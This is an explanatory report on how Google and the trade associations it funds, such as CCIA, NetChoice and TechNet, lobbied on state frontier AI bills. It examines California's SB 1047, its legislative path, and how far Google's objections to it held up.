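# Google and Alphabet-funded trade associations on state frontier AI bills

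## What is a state frontier AI bill, and how do companies oppose one?

A state frontier AI bill is proposed US state legislation that puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly to prevent catastrophic harm. California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*). New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Google develops the Gemini models, so bills like these would regulate it directly. It has responded to them in its own letters and statements and through trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby on their shared interests. Google's paid memberships include NetChoice and the Computer and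 Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

### Frontier bills and other AI bills

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes frontier models as large, general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and that people reuse across many applications. A statute needs a more precise definition, usually based on the amount of computation used in training. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including Google DeepMind.

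In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the best models of the moment, but in a bill it is any model that crosses the bill's computing threshold, so a model can fit the first definition without fitting the second. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an April 2024 analysis of the bill by Senate Judiciary Committee staff for committee members, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models. Yet the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, put the largest models of that time at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold.

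The other AI bills that the committee listed beside SB 1047 had different aims. SB 942 addressed problems such as deepfakes by requiring providers of generative AI to label synthetic content and offer a tool for detecting it. AB 2930 required impact assessments from firms that build or use automated tools to make consequential decisions about people, such as hiring decisions. SB 896 required state agencies to tell the public when they were communicating with an AI system, such as a chatbot. These bills address particular uses of AI and the people they affect, while a frontier bill addresses the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

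AB 2013 is a harder case because it required developers to publish documentation of their training data. But it applied to AI systems regardless of capability and didn't address catastrophe, so it doesn't count as a frontier bill here.

The distinction matters when reading lobbying letters because the same associations write about all of these bills. In April 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) led a coalition against AB 1018, another bill on automated decisions, and complained that it reached businesses of all sizes in every industry. That complaint does not apply to SB 53, which covers a handful of developers, so a letter against AB 1018 is poor evidence of what its signatories think about SB 53.

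### The route through the California legislature

A California bill has to pass the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly before it goes to the governor. The California Budget Center's *How California Policies Are Made* lists things an outsider can do before any vote, such as suggesting bill ideas to legislators or building a relationship with their staff. Companies and associations can do all of these things, and most of this activity leaves no public record.

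**Policy committees.** The leadership of each house sends a bill to one or more committees based on the bill's subject. SB 1047 went to two in the Senate and two in the Assembly. An opponent can write to the committee, meet its members and staff, press the bill's author for amendments, and testify. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript of the hearing day on which that committee passed SB 1047, shows the chair allowing each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organization and a position. Opponents therefore have to make detailed objections in letters or private meetings.

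A bill can be amended at every stage. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a log of official actions on the bill, shows eight rounds of amendments between 20 March and 3 July 2024. An organization that opposed the April text of SB 1047 therefore did not necessarily oppose the text that reached the governor.

**Appropriations.** The Sacramento lobbyist Chris Micheli (2024) explains in *CA Legislative Explainer* that a bill the Legislature's lawyers mark as "fiscal" normally goes next to the Appropriations Committee of the house. If its cost reaches a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate), it generally goes on the committee's "suspense file". Twice a year the committee announces in quick succession which of the hundreds of bills on the file will move on, often with amendments. The rest are dead for the year. According to the California Budget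 Center, the chairs typically give no public reason.

That makes Appropriations a good place to stop a bill quietly. The Senate Appropriations Committee keeps the letters it receives, but its staff do not list supporters and opponents in their fiscal analyses. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's suspense file on 6 May 2024 and came off it, amended, ten days later. In the Assembly, one company's approach did become public. On 23 July, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired Assembly Appropriations, and signalled that it could support the bill if it changed (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

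**Floor votes and the second house.** Most bills need a simple majority of the full house, which is 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. At this stage, opponents have to persuade members one by one. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The bill then repeated the process in the Assembly, which gave opponents a second set of committees to lobby. If the second house amends a bill, the bill returns to the first house for a "concurrence" vote on the changes.

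The governor can sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens. The governor's deadline for the 2026 session was 30 September, according to CalChamber (2026).

At this point an opponent can send a veto request, a letter asking the governor to reject a bill, or to reject it if it passes. The conditional form lets a company write before the legislature has finished voting. A veto request is attractive to opponents who have lost in committee and on the floor because they now have one person to persuade. It is also harder for outsiders to follow, because committee staff write no analysis for the governor and the public generally learns of a request when the sender or a journalist publishes it. The governor's office may also say little. While SB 1047 was pending, a spokesperson told the Los Angeles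 Times that the office does not typically comment on pending legislation.

### Registered positions

A letter to a committee normally states a position on the bill, and lobbyists in Sacramento choose from a fairly standard scale.

| Position | What the signatory means |
|---|---|
| Support | It wants the bill to pass. |
| Support if amended | It would support the bill after certain changes, but does not support it yet. |
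| Neutral | It takes no side, sometimes because an amendment has met its objection. |
| Concerns | It objects to parts of the bill without formally opposing it. |
| Oppose unless amended | It opposes the bill, but would drop its opposition if the author made named changes. |
| Oppose | It wants the bill to fail. |

"Oppose unless amended" is the easiest of these to misread because the letters tend to be polite. In January 2026, TechNet (2026), a lobbying network of technology executives, led a coalition letter on AB 883, a bill about the personal information of judges and elected officials. The signatories said they shared the bill's goal but opposed it unless it was amended. A group that takes this position is offering to negotiate, but it opposes the bill as written.

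Organizations can change their positions on a bill as it is amended. At the Assembly Judiciary hearing of 2 July 2024, three labor unions withdrew their opposition to a bill about a transit inspector because the committee had amended it, while the transit agency kept its position of "support if amended".

Before a hearing, committee staff prepare a bill analysis, which the California State Assembly defines as a brief summary of a measure's purpose, content and effect. Many committees end the analysis with a list of the organizations that have taken a position. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for the hearing of 18 June, lists them under four headings: support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. Nineteen organizations are listed under "opposition", including CCIA, TechNet, CalChamber and the Chamber of Progress.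 Two more, including the software association BSA, are listed under "oppose unless amended". Google is not listed under any of the four headings.

One can infer little from a name missing from a committee's list, because committees differ in what they record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list for the same bill had only two headings, support and opposition. The California State Senate's *Position Letters* gives one Senate committee's rules from 2020, which counted "oppose unless amended" as opposition but treated "support if amended" and letters of concern as no position. The Senate Human Services Committee records neither of the two conditional positions, and the Senate Elections Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters* and the Senate Environmental Quality Committee's *Letters of Support and Opposition* also exclude both. The same "oppose unless amended" letter could therefore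 get a company listed as an opponent in one committee's analysis and left out of another's.

A name can also be missing for procedural reasons. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* sets the normal deadline for letters at noon a week before the hearing, and later letters may be left out of the analysis. The Senate committee with the 2020 rules also left out organizations that had written only to earlier committees. Google's absence from the June 2024 list is therefore good evidence that staff had no position from Google to list for that hearing. It doesn't show whether Google held private meetings or sent letters later.

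A list of opponents can also overstate the number of independent objections. Several associations may sign one coalition letter, often drafted by one of them, and each can then appear as a separate opponent. CalChamber wrote to the Assembly committee about SB 1047 on behalf of such a coalition, so the nineteen names did not each represent an independently written objection.

It would be better to read the letters themselves, but they are laborious to get in California. CalMatters (2026) reported in March that the letters are public records and legislative staff usually provide them on request, but the Legislature does not post them online. Anyone who wants them has to ask separately about each bill, and the Legislature considers more than 2,000 a year. Otherwise, outsiders must rely on the analyses and the brief testimony at hearings. Jerry Hill, a former Democratic senator, complained to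 CalMatters that some committee staff slant the analyses they write. Two bills introduced in February 2026 would have required the Legislature to publish the letters, but neither had received a hearing by May, when CalMatters (2026) described them as apparently dead for the year. Some associations publish letters themselves, including CCIA, which hosts the AB 883 and AB 1018 coalition letters on its website, although TechNet and CalChamber led them.

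### Direct and indirect advocacy

In this report, direct advocacy means letters, testimony, statements and lobbying by Google or its parent company, Alphabet, in its own name. Indirect advocacy means the same activities by an association that Google or Alphabet funds.

In an invented example, a developer called Larkspur AI engages in direct advocacy by writing to a committee that it will oppose a bill unless the author narrows the reporting rules. Larkspur also pays dues to the Western Software League, which sends the governor a letter asking for a veto and does not mention Larkspur in it. For Larkspur, the letter is indirect advocacy. If Larkspur had signed it, its signature would have been direct advocacy, even though someone else wrote the text.

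"Indirect" refers only to money and membership. Larkspur may have asked for the veto letter, approved it, argued against it inside the League or never seen it. Larkspur and the League also asked for different things in their letters. Someone who read only Larkspur's would think the company wanted a narrower bill, but the League's letter alone might give the impression that it wanted no bill at all.

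The patchwork argument is that differing state laws cost so much to obey that only a national rule is acceptable. This usually means preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2024, the industry coalition against SB 1047 made a version of this argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee, warning that a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" would further fracture the American regulatory landscape.

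### Timeline

- **7 February 2024:** Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **12 June 2025:** New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate strikes out a proposed moratorium, which would have stopped states enforcing AI laws for a term of years.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act in New York.
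- **1 January 2027:** The RAISE Act takes effect, according to Mondaq (April 2026), in "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models".

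## Which trade associations does Alphabet fund, and what do the records show?

Google publishes an annual list of the groups it pays. The 2025 edition, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, CalChamber, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. It does not include INCOMPAS, an association of telecommunications and internet companies.

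An "Alphabet-funded" trade association is, in practice, one paid by Google, a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet. Google's policy team makes the payments, Alphabet's board oversees them, and Alphabet's shareholders vote on proposals about them.

The list is good evidence that Google pays the groups on it, but it is incomplete. Google includes only the politically engaged groups that receive "the most substantial contributions" from its US Government Affairs and Public Policy team, and it doesn't give a cut-off. INCOMPAS could be missing because Google has left, pays too little to qualify, or pays through another part of the company. Google's membership of INCOMPAS is best treated as unconfirmed.

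The associations wrote their letters on SB 1047 in 2024, so a list from 2025 does not prove that Google was paying each of them at the time. There is also older evidence for CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet.

A group's presence on the list also doesn't mean that Google agrees with it. The list has hundreds of entries, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Federalist Society, several universities and the YWCA of Cambridge. It also includes the Brookings Institution, the source of the estimate of how many companies SB 53 covers.

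### CCIA

CCIA was founded in 1972 and has offices in Washington, Brussels and the UK. It describes itself as a not-for-profit association of communications and technology firms, and says its members employ more than 1.6 million workers. Much of its work does not concern AI. Axios' *Big Tech's shifting lobbying army* (2019), a guide to the industry's lobbying groups, described CCIA as defending the largest technology companies against charges of monopoly. CCIA runs a State Policy Center and a litigation center, which files briefs in other parties' cases and challenges laws in court.

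Axios named Google, Facebook and Amazon as CCIA members in 2019, and Google was still paying CCIA in 2025. Google also has a seat on the board. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists nine people, including Rachel Wolbers of Google and representatives of Amazon, Apple and EchoStar. The chairman, Edward Black, is CCIA's former chief executive.

Google's board seat gives it a formal role in running CCIA, which dues alone would not show. But CCIA does not explain there what its directors decide. They might approve individual letters on bills, or set a budget and broad priorities and leave the letters to staff.

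### NetChoice

NetChoice is an association of online businesses with a more openly ideological purpose. Its *About Us* page gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression" and lists limited government among its principles. It lobbies in the states and often sues them. It has sued Maine, South Dakota, Maryland and several other states over laws on taxes or online services, and joined CCIA in challenging content-moderation laws in Florida and Texas. An association that litigates can keep fighting a bill after the governor signs it, as the plaintiff, without any member joining the case.

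One of these lawsuits, NetChoice's challenge to California's law on children's social media feeds (SB 976), includes evidence that Google is a member. *Cleland Declaration* (Cleland, 2026), by NetChoice's general counsel, lists Google, Amazon, Meta, Netflix, PayPal, Pinterest and Snap among the group's members. The list looks partly out of date because it includes Oath, a name that Verizon dropped for its media business in 2019, but its inclusion of Google matches Google's own disclosure. CCIA's *Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), filed jointly with NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, also lists YouTube, which Google owns, among the services that NetChoice's members operate.

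The three associations worked together on that brief, which concerned the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon. Google was paying all three by 2025. Members pay for a shared program, and some of it will serve other members more than Google.

It is unclear whether Google has a seat on NetChoice's board. NetChoice's staff page lists only one director, Chris Cox, who helped write Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

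NetChoice belongs to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together state legislators and companies to draft model bills and once named NetChoice its private-sector member of the year. Shareholders pointed out in 2024 that Alphabet is not a member of ALEC, but that NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce, both of which Google pays, sit on ALEC's Private Enterprise Advisory Council. Google's money can therefore support an association that works on state legislation through ALEC. This does not establish that Google asked for that work or knew the details.

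### TechNet and the other associations

TechNet, the network of technology executives that led the AB 883 letter, has members in fields from finance to advanced energy. The campaign group Tech Oversight's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024) recorded Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members in January 2022. TechNet lists Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, on its Executive Council, along with his counterpart at Amazon and executives from Intuit, Box and Nasdaq. Walker also oversees Google's direct advocacy, since the company's head of government affairs reports to him.

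The remaining associations are less well documented. Google's own list supports its connection with five of them.

| Association | Whom it represents | Evidence on Google's membership |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Technology and communications firms | Named as a member in 2019; on Google's 2025 list; Google seat on the board |
| NetChoice | Online businesses | YouTube named in 2023; Google named in a court declaration; on Google's 2025 list |
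| TechNet | Technology companies and their executives | Named as a member in January 2022; on Google's 2025 list; Google seat on the Executive Council |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, from a center-left position | On Google's 2025 list |
| CalChamber | California employers in all industries | On Google's 2025 list |
| CTA | Consumer technology companies | On Google's 2025 list |
| SIIA | Software and information companies | On Google's 2025 list |
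| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Employers in Silicon Valley | On Google's 2025 list |
| INCOMPAS | Telecommunications and internet companies | Unconfirmed; not on Google's 2025 list |

These associations differ in how much a frontier AI bill matters to their members. Most employers in CalChamber will never train a model that crosses SB 53's computing threshold, while several of TechNet's largest members might.

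Google also pays groups in the other states that have considered frontier bills, including Tech:NYC, the Business Council of New York State and the Illinois Chamber of Commerce. The list also includes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most capable models.

### What Alphabet discloses about its payments

Google names the trade associations it funds but does not publish how much it gives each one. A reader therefore cannot tell whether Google is NetChoice's largest funder or one of its smallest.

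Most tax-exempt organizations in the US file a public tax return, Form 990, each year. A trade association's return gives its total revenue and the pay of its senior staff, but the association does not have to make public what each member paid. A large rise in revenue might suggest that members had decided to spend more on a fight, but it would not show which members.

Google's *Transparency* policy page, last updated in February 2026, describes who supervises the spending. Karan Bhatia, the head of government affairs and public policy, works with Walker, who reports to the chief executive. A committee of Alphabet's independent directors reviews the company's lobbying every year.

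Google also prohibits trade associations from using its dues for "political expenditures". It states this in a letter to each group with every payment and reserves the right to stop paying if it finds a breach. Google doesn't define the term there, but it most naturally means spending on elections rather than lobbying on bills, since lobbying is a large part of what these associations do for their members. If so, the rule doesn't restrict letters opposing SB 1047.

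Google says it respects its trade associations' independence and does not necessarily endorse their whole agenda, but it does not say which of their positions it rejects. LobbyMap's *Google*, an assessment of the company's climate lobbying, criticized it for naming its associations on its website without giving their positions on climate policy.

Google does try to influence trade associations from the inside, at least on climate, and it will describe those efforts when shareholders press it. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2023), the document that companies send to shareholders before a vote, the board said that Google was a founding member of the US Chamber of Commerce's climate task force and had worked within it for constructive engagement on climate policy. The board also said that Google staff took part in discussions on the Business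 Roundtable's energy and environment committee. Google's Transparency page has no such account for AI. Google says there that it supports "flexible policies" with appropriate safeguards, without mentioning any state bill.

### Shareholder proposals for fuller disclosure

Some shareholders have asked Alphabet to publish the missing figures. The proposal in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Lobbying Expenditures Disclosure* (2022) covered both Alphabet's own lobbying and its lobbying through associations. The 2023 version asked for an annual report on the company's lobbying policies, how management and the board decide on payments, and the amount and recipient of every payment for direct or indirect lobbying.

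In 2023, the proposal's supporters complained that Alphabet listed 369 associations, social welfare groups and nonprofits without disclosing what it paid them or how much of the money went to lobbying. They worried mainly that an association might lobby against Alphabet's stated positions. For instance, Alphabet says it wants action on climate change, but the Business Roundtable lobbied against the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law with large subsidies for clean energy.

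The board opposed the proposal. It argued that Google's website already contained much of the information and that directors and senior managers supervised the spending. It also cited the CPA-Zicklin Index, a ranking of companies' political disclosure, which had placed Alphabet in its top category. The Italian asset manager Anima, explaining why it would vote for the proposal, said that the index does not cover lobbying disclosure and that Google had never clarified whether its ban on political expenditures included lobbying. Both objections seem right. The board described the information that Google publishes, but the proposal was about the amounts, which Google does not publish.

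The proposal received 17.85% of the vote in 2023, according to *Lobbying report at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in a database run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network. A separate proposal that year asked how Alphabet deals with conflicts between its climate commitments and its lobbying, including lobbying through associations. It received 14.19%, according to PRI's *Paris-Aligned Climate Lobbying*.

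These percentages understate support among ordinary shareholders because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each. Shareholders seeking equal voting rights calculated in 2024 that the two men controlled over 51% of the votes with less than 12% of the stock. On those figures, no proposal can pass unless at least one founder supports it. If both founders voted against the 2023 lobbying proposal and everyone else voted, the 17.85% in favor came from the remaining 49% of votes, so about 36% of outside votes supported it. That share would be higher if some outside shareholders did not vote. The proposal's supporters said a majority of outside shareholders had backed it in 2022, so support had probably fallen by 2023, though it remained substantial.

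United Church Funds brought the proposal back in 2024, with the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate as co-filer. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024), the board repeated most of its earlier reply and again recommended that stockholders vote against the proposal.

A later, narrower proposal concerned whether Alphabet's lobbying, both direct and through associations, was consistent with its child safety policies. TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* reports 655 million votes for and 11.8 billion against. PRI's *Child Safety Lobbying Report at Google Inc. (Alphabet, Inc.)* puts support at 5.25%, which is roughly 11% of outside votes on the same assumptions as before. Support was much lower than in 2023, although the two proposals made different requests.

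Shareholders may have since turned to other subjects. Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc* reports twelve shareholder proposals at the June 2026 meeting and describes ten topics, which include board oversight of AI but not lobbying.

### How to read a lobbying report

Companies and associations that employ lobbyists also have to file reports with the government. These reports include figures that are not on Google's website, but they rarely make clear what a company wanted.

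Organizations report lobbying on federal proposals, such as the 2025 moratorium, to Congress every quarter on Form LD-2. The form lists their total spending on federal lobbying, the issues and bills they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the names of their lobbyists. In California, organizations that employ or hire lobbyists report lobbying on state bills, such as SB 1047, to the Secretary of State every quarter on Form 635. That form lists the bills and covers payments to lobbyists and lobbying firms.

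Shareholders put Alphabet's federal lobbying spending at about $105.8 million for 2015 to 2021 and $119.0 million for 2015 to 2022, which implies about $13.2 million in 2022. They also counted at least 39 states where Alphabet lobbied that year, and the federal total excludes state lobbying.

However, filers do not have to divide the total among bills. Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented developer from the earlier example, reports $300,000 for a quarter and lists five bills. It may have spent nearly all the money on one bill and mentioned the other four in a single meeting.

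Filers also don't have to say which side they took. The shareholders behind the child-safety proposal named several federal bills on which Alphabet had reported lobbying, including the Kids Online Safety Act, the EARN IT Act and the STOP CSAM Act. To show that Alphabet had opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, they had to cite a Wall Street Journal report that the company helped lead the industry's campaign against it. They offered no such evidence for most of the other federal bills, which would be listed the same way if Alphabet had supported them.

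The opposite case appears in Alphabet's 2023 reply on climate. The board said that Google's federal report for the last quarter of 2022 covered several climate and energy measures, including the energy provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act. It said all of them were consistent with its advocacy for ambitious climate policy. Here too, the evidence of Google's position came from outside the filing, this time from the company itself.

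An entry for SB 1047 on a Form 635 needs the same caution. The bill's last three months, from the Assembly Judiciary hearing to the veto, fell within a single reporting period. A company that asked for amendments in July and one that asked for a veto in September would both have listed the same bill number. An association's report also does not show which members wanted the lobbying.

A search for California filings under one version of Google's name can miss filings under another, because the state has no common identifier for organizations. CalMatters' *Google Inc*, a page in its database on the Legislature, links seven versions of the company's name in government records, including "Google LLC" and "Google Client Services LLC".

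## What did Google itself object to in California's SB 1047?

Google objected that SB 1047 would undercut innovation, do little about the known risks of AI, and make California a bad place to develop it. The first two objections come from a June 2024 letter to Assembly members and the Newsom administration from Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, summarized the letter in one sentence without quoting it. In August, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Google's warning to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The warning may come from Friend's letter or from another one.

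Google also took the position "oppose unless amended", so it presumably wanted particular changes, but Korte and Gardiner do not report any. That leaves three general complaints to test against the bill.

### The bill in June 2024

Wiener amended SB 1047 on 5 June, and on 18 June he accepted a long set of further amendments from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Friend could have been writing about either version. The description below follows the version with the committee's amendments, which its staff set out in *SB 1047* (2024).

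The bill applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body called the Frontier Model Division could change the computing thresholds, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

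The developer's main duties were meant to prevent critical harm, which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model acting autonomously, in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
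- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that was already publicly accessible did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol. In it, the developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, name the tests that would support this, and state when it would shut the model down. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

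Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. From 2028 it would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. After release, a senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it.

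The bill also required companies that operated large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the work down.

The Attorney General could sue over violations. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. If Larkspur AI, the invented developer, had spent $200 million on a model, excluding labor, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A court could also order the company to delete the model.

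### Google's late entry

Wiener introduced the bill in February. Korte and Gardiner reported on 26 June that companies like Google and Meta had followed it closely for months but had mostly let trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress speak publicly for them. That had changed in the weeks before the report, as the bill moved through the Legislature with little resistance. Meta sent its own letter on 25 June.

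The hearings fit this account. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the 18 June hearing, shows that TechNet, CCIA, the Chamber of Progress, CTA and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group registered opposition in person. Nobody spoke for Google at that hearing or at the Assembly Judiciary hearing on 2 July.

Google seems to have put a position on record between the two hearings, since the committee analysis for 18 June did not list one. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the Assembly Judiciary Committee's later analysis listed Google as opposing the bill unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. Google's listed position was therefore softer than IBM's and firmer than Meta's, although Meta's letter said that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands"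 AI.

Friend wrote to the governor's staff as well as to legislators while the bill still faced two Assembly committees and a floor vote. Korte and Gardiner suggest this made sense because warnings about the tech industry's future did not seem to be persuading legislators but might persuade Newsom, who had said at a San Francisco summit in May that over-regulation could put the state "in a perilous position".

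### Would the bill have undercut innovation?

The best evidence for Google's first complaint comes from the committee that was trying to improve the bill. If a customer fine-tuned a developer's model and made it dangerous, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy until the customer had used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to make a covered model. The committee's staff wrote that it was not clear whether a customer could use that much. According to leaked figures, which the staff warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI said that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original training. A customer could therefore change a model's behavior long before becoming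 responsible for it.

The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold starting in 2027. Google could reasonably have objected both to keeping the original number until then and to leaving developers unsure which threshold would apply to a model planned for 2028.

Another difficulty was that a developer had to write its protocol before it had a model to test. Under the "limited duty exemption" in the 5 June version, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training, that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. CalChamber complained that developers could not know this in advance. The committee agreed that the exemption made little sense but responded by removing it, so developers would have to meet the full set of duties for every covered model. If Friend wrote her letter before 18 June, she may have been objecting to a clause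 that was about to be removed, but if she wrote it afterwards, the bill was already stricter in this respect.

At the hearings, Wiener answered opponents who made the same complaint as Google, though he did not mention Google by name. He said that all the large labs had already promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do safety evaluations, and that the bill only required them to keep that promise. Ari Kagan, a startup founder who testified for one of the bill's sponsors on 18 June, named Google among the companies that had made the Seoul commitment. Wiener also stressed that developers had to reduce risks rather than eliminate them.

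This is a good reply to anyone who says the testing was impossible. It is weaker against the complaint that the bill would discourage innovation, because a legal duty is more burdensome than a promise to do the same thing. A company can revise a voluntary policy that proves impractical. Under SB 1047, it would have needed to satisfy the Attorney General, and perhaps a court, that the remaining risk was not "unreasonable".

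Wiener also argued that liability under SB 1047 was far narrower than under existing law. At the 2 July hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, he pointed out that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, while only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. He was right about who could sue. But the bill also said that its duties were cumulative with those in other laws, so a developer would have faced the Attorney General in addition to private plaintiffs.

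It is hard to say how much innovation the bill would have prevented. The committee's staff thought its requirements "not onerous" and noted that they applied only to models costing over $100 million. Google could have afforded the audits. Its stronger objection is that the bill held developers responsible for things they could not fully control, and the committee largely conceded this about fine-tuning.

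### Would it have missed the known risks?

Friend's second complaint, in Politico's summary, was that the bill did not substantially address "known risks and harms". This complaint can be understood in two ways.

She may have meant harms that AI was already causing, such as deepfakes or discrimination by automated systems. If so, her complaint was accurate, since neither was a critical harm under the bill unless it reached the scale of a catastrophe. Wiener said openly that the bill was about models that did not exist yet. The committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that even GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

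But the bill was never meant to do that, so it is odd to fault it for not doing so. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that other bills then before the Legislature dealt with algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and that this was no reason to leave model development unregulated. On 18 June, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked him what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. He answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media, and had acted only after the damage was done. The committee's staff quoted a similar warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for frontier systems to cause concrete harms.

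On the other reading, Friend meant that the bill would not do much even about catastrophic risks, which would be a more serious criticism. The obvious support for it is the computing threshold, because training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The staff recognized this too, writing that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a critical harm and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The Division's power to update the threshold was meant to deal with both possibilities, but covering a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch would have required a new law.

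The second reading gives Google the better argument, but Politico's one sentence does not show that Google made it.

### Would California have been one of the least favorable places?

Google's comparison had some merit within the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the AI laws that other states had passed by then. Utah, for instance, required generative AI systems to tell consumers that they were synthetic, and Colorado required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Neither law was mainly about catastrophe, so a state that could stop a company from releasing its best model would have stood out.

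Google also had more at stake in California than a company that only trained models, because it sells computing power through Google Cloud. It would have had to follow the rules for developers and also check the customers of its computing clusters, which the bill defined as capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A customer would need about 11 and a half days at that speed to reach 10^26 operations, so the definition targeted very large facilities of the kind Google runs.

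The June text would also have required developers that sold access to covered models, and companies that operated computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule. Cluster operators, but not developers, could still have offered discounts to public bodies and academic institutions and for noncommercial research. For a company that sells both AI models and computing power, the requirement could have limited private deals with large business customers. It has little to do with catastrophic harm, and Google would have had reason to want it removed, but that doesn't show that Google asked for its removal.

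Google's phrase "one of the world's least favorable" is harder to defend. The committee's staff noted that the comparable threshold in the European Union's AI Act was 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so the European law reached smaller models. A full ranking would also have to compare what each law required once a model was covered, and Google did not attempt one in the quoted sentence.

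Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that opponents had also warned that companies would leave over California's data privacy law, and that the companies had stayed. He added that they would face liability for harm in any other state they moved to. The June version of the bill also defined a developer without mentioning where training took place, so moving a data center to Nevada would not obviously have exempted a company. These points make a mass departure unlikely, but companies might still have put their next project elsewhere, which is probably the more realistic worry.

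### What the August amendments changed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–3 on 15 August, with amendments that entered the text on 19 August, according to FastDemocracy. A news report from that week, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, described Wiener's concessions as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Some of the changes came from Anthropic's suggestions.

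Wiener's most prominent concession was removing the perjury clause. Some opponents had claimed that the bill could send developers to jail, which Wiener called a scare tactic, since the clause applied only to people who deliberately lied to the government. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill* reports that developers no longer risked perjury charges if they certified a model as reasonably safe and it then caused harm.

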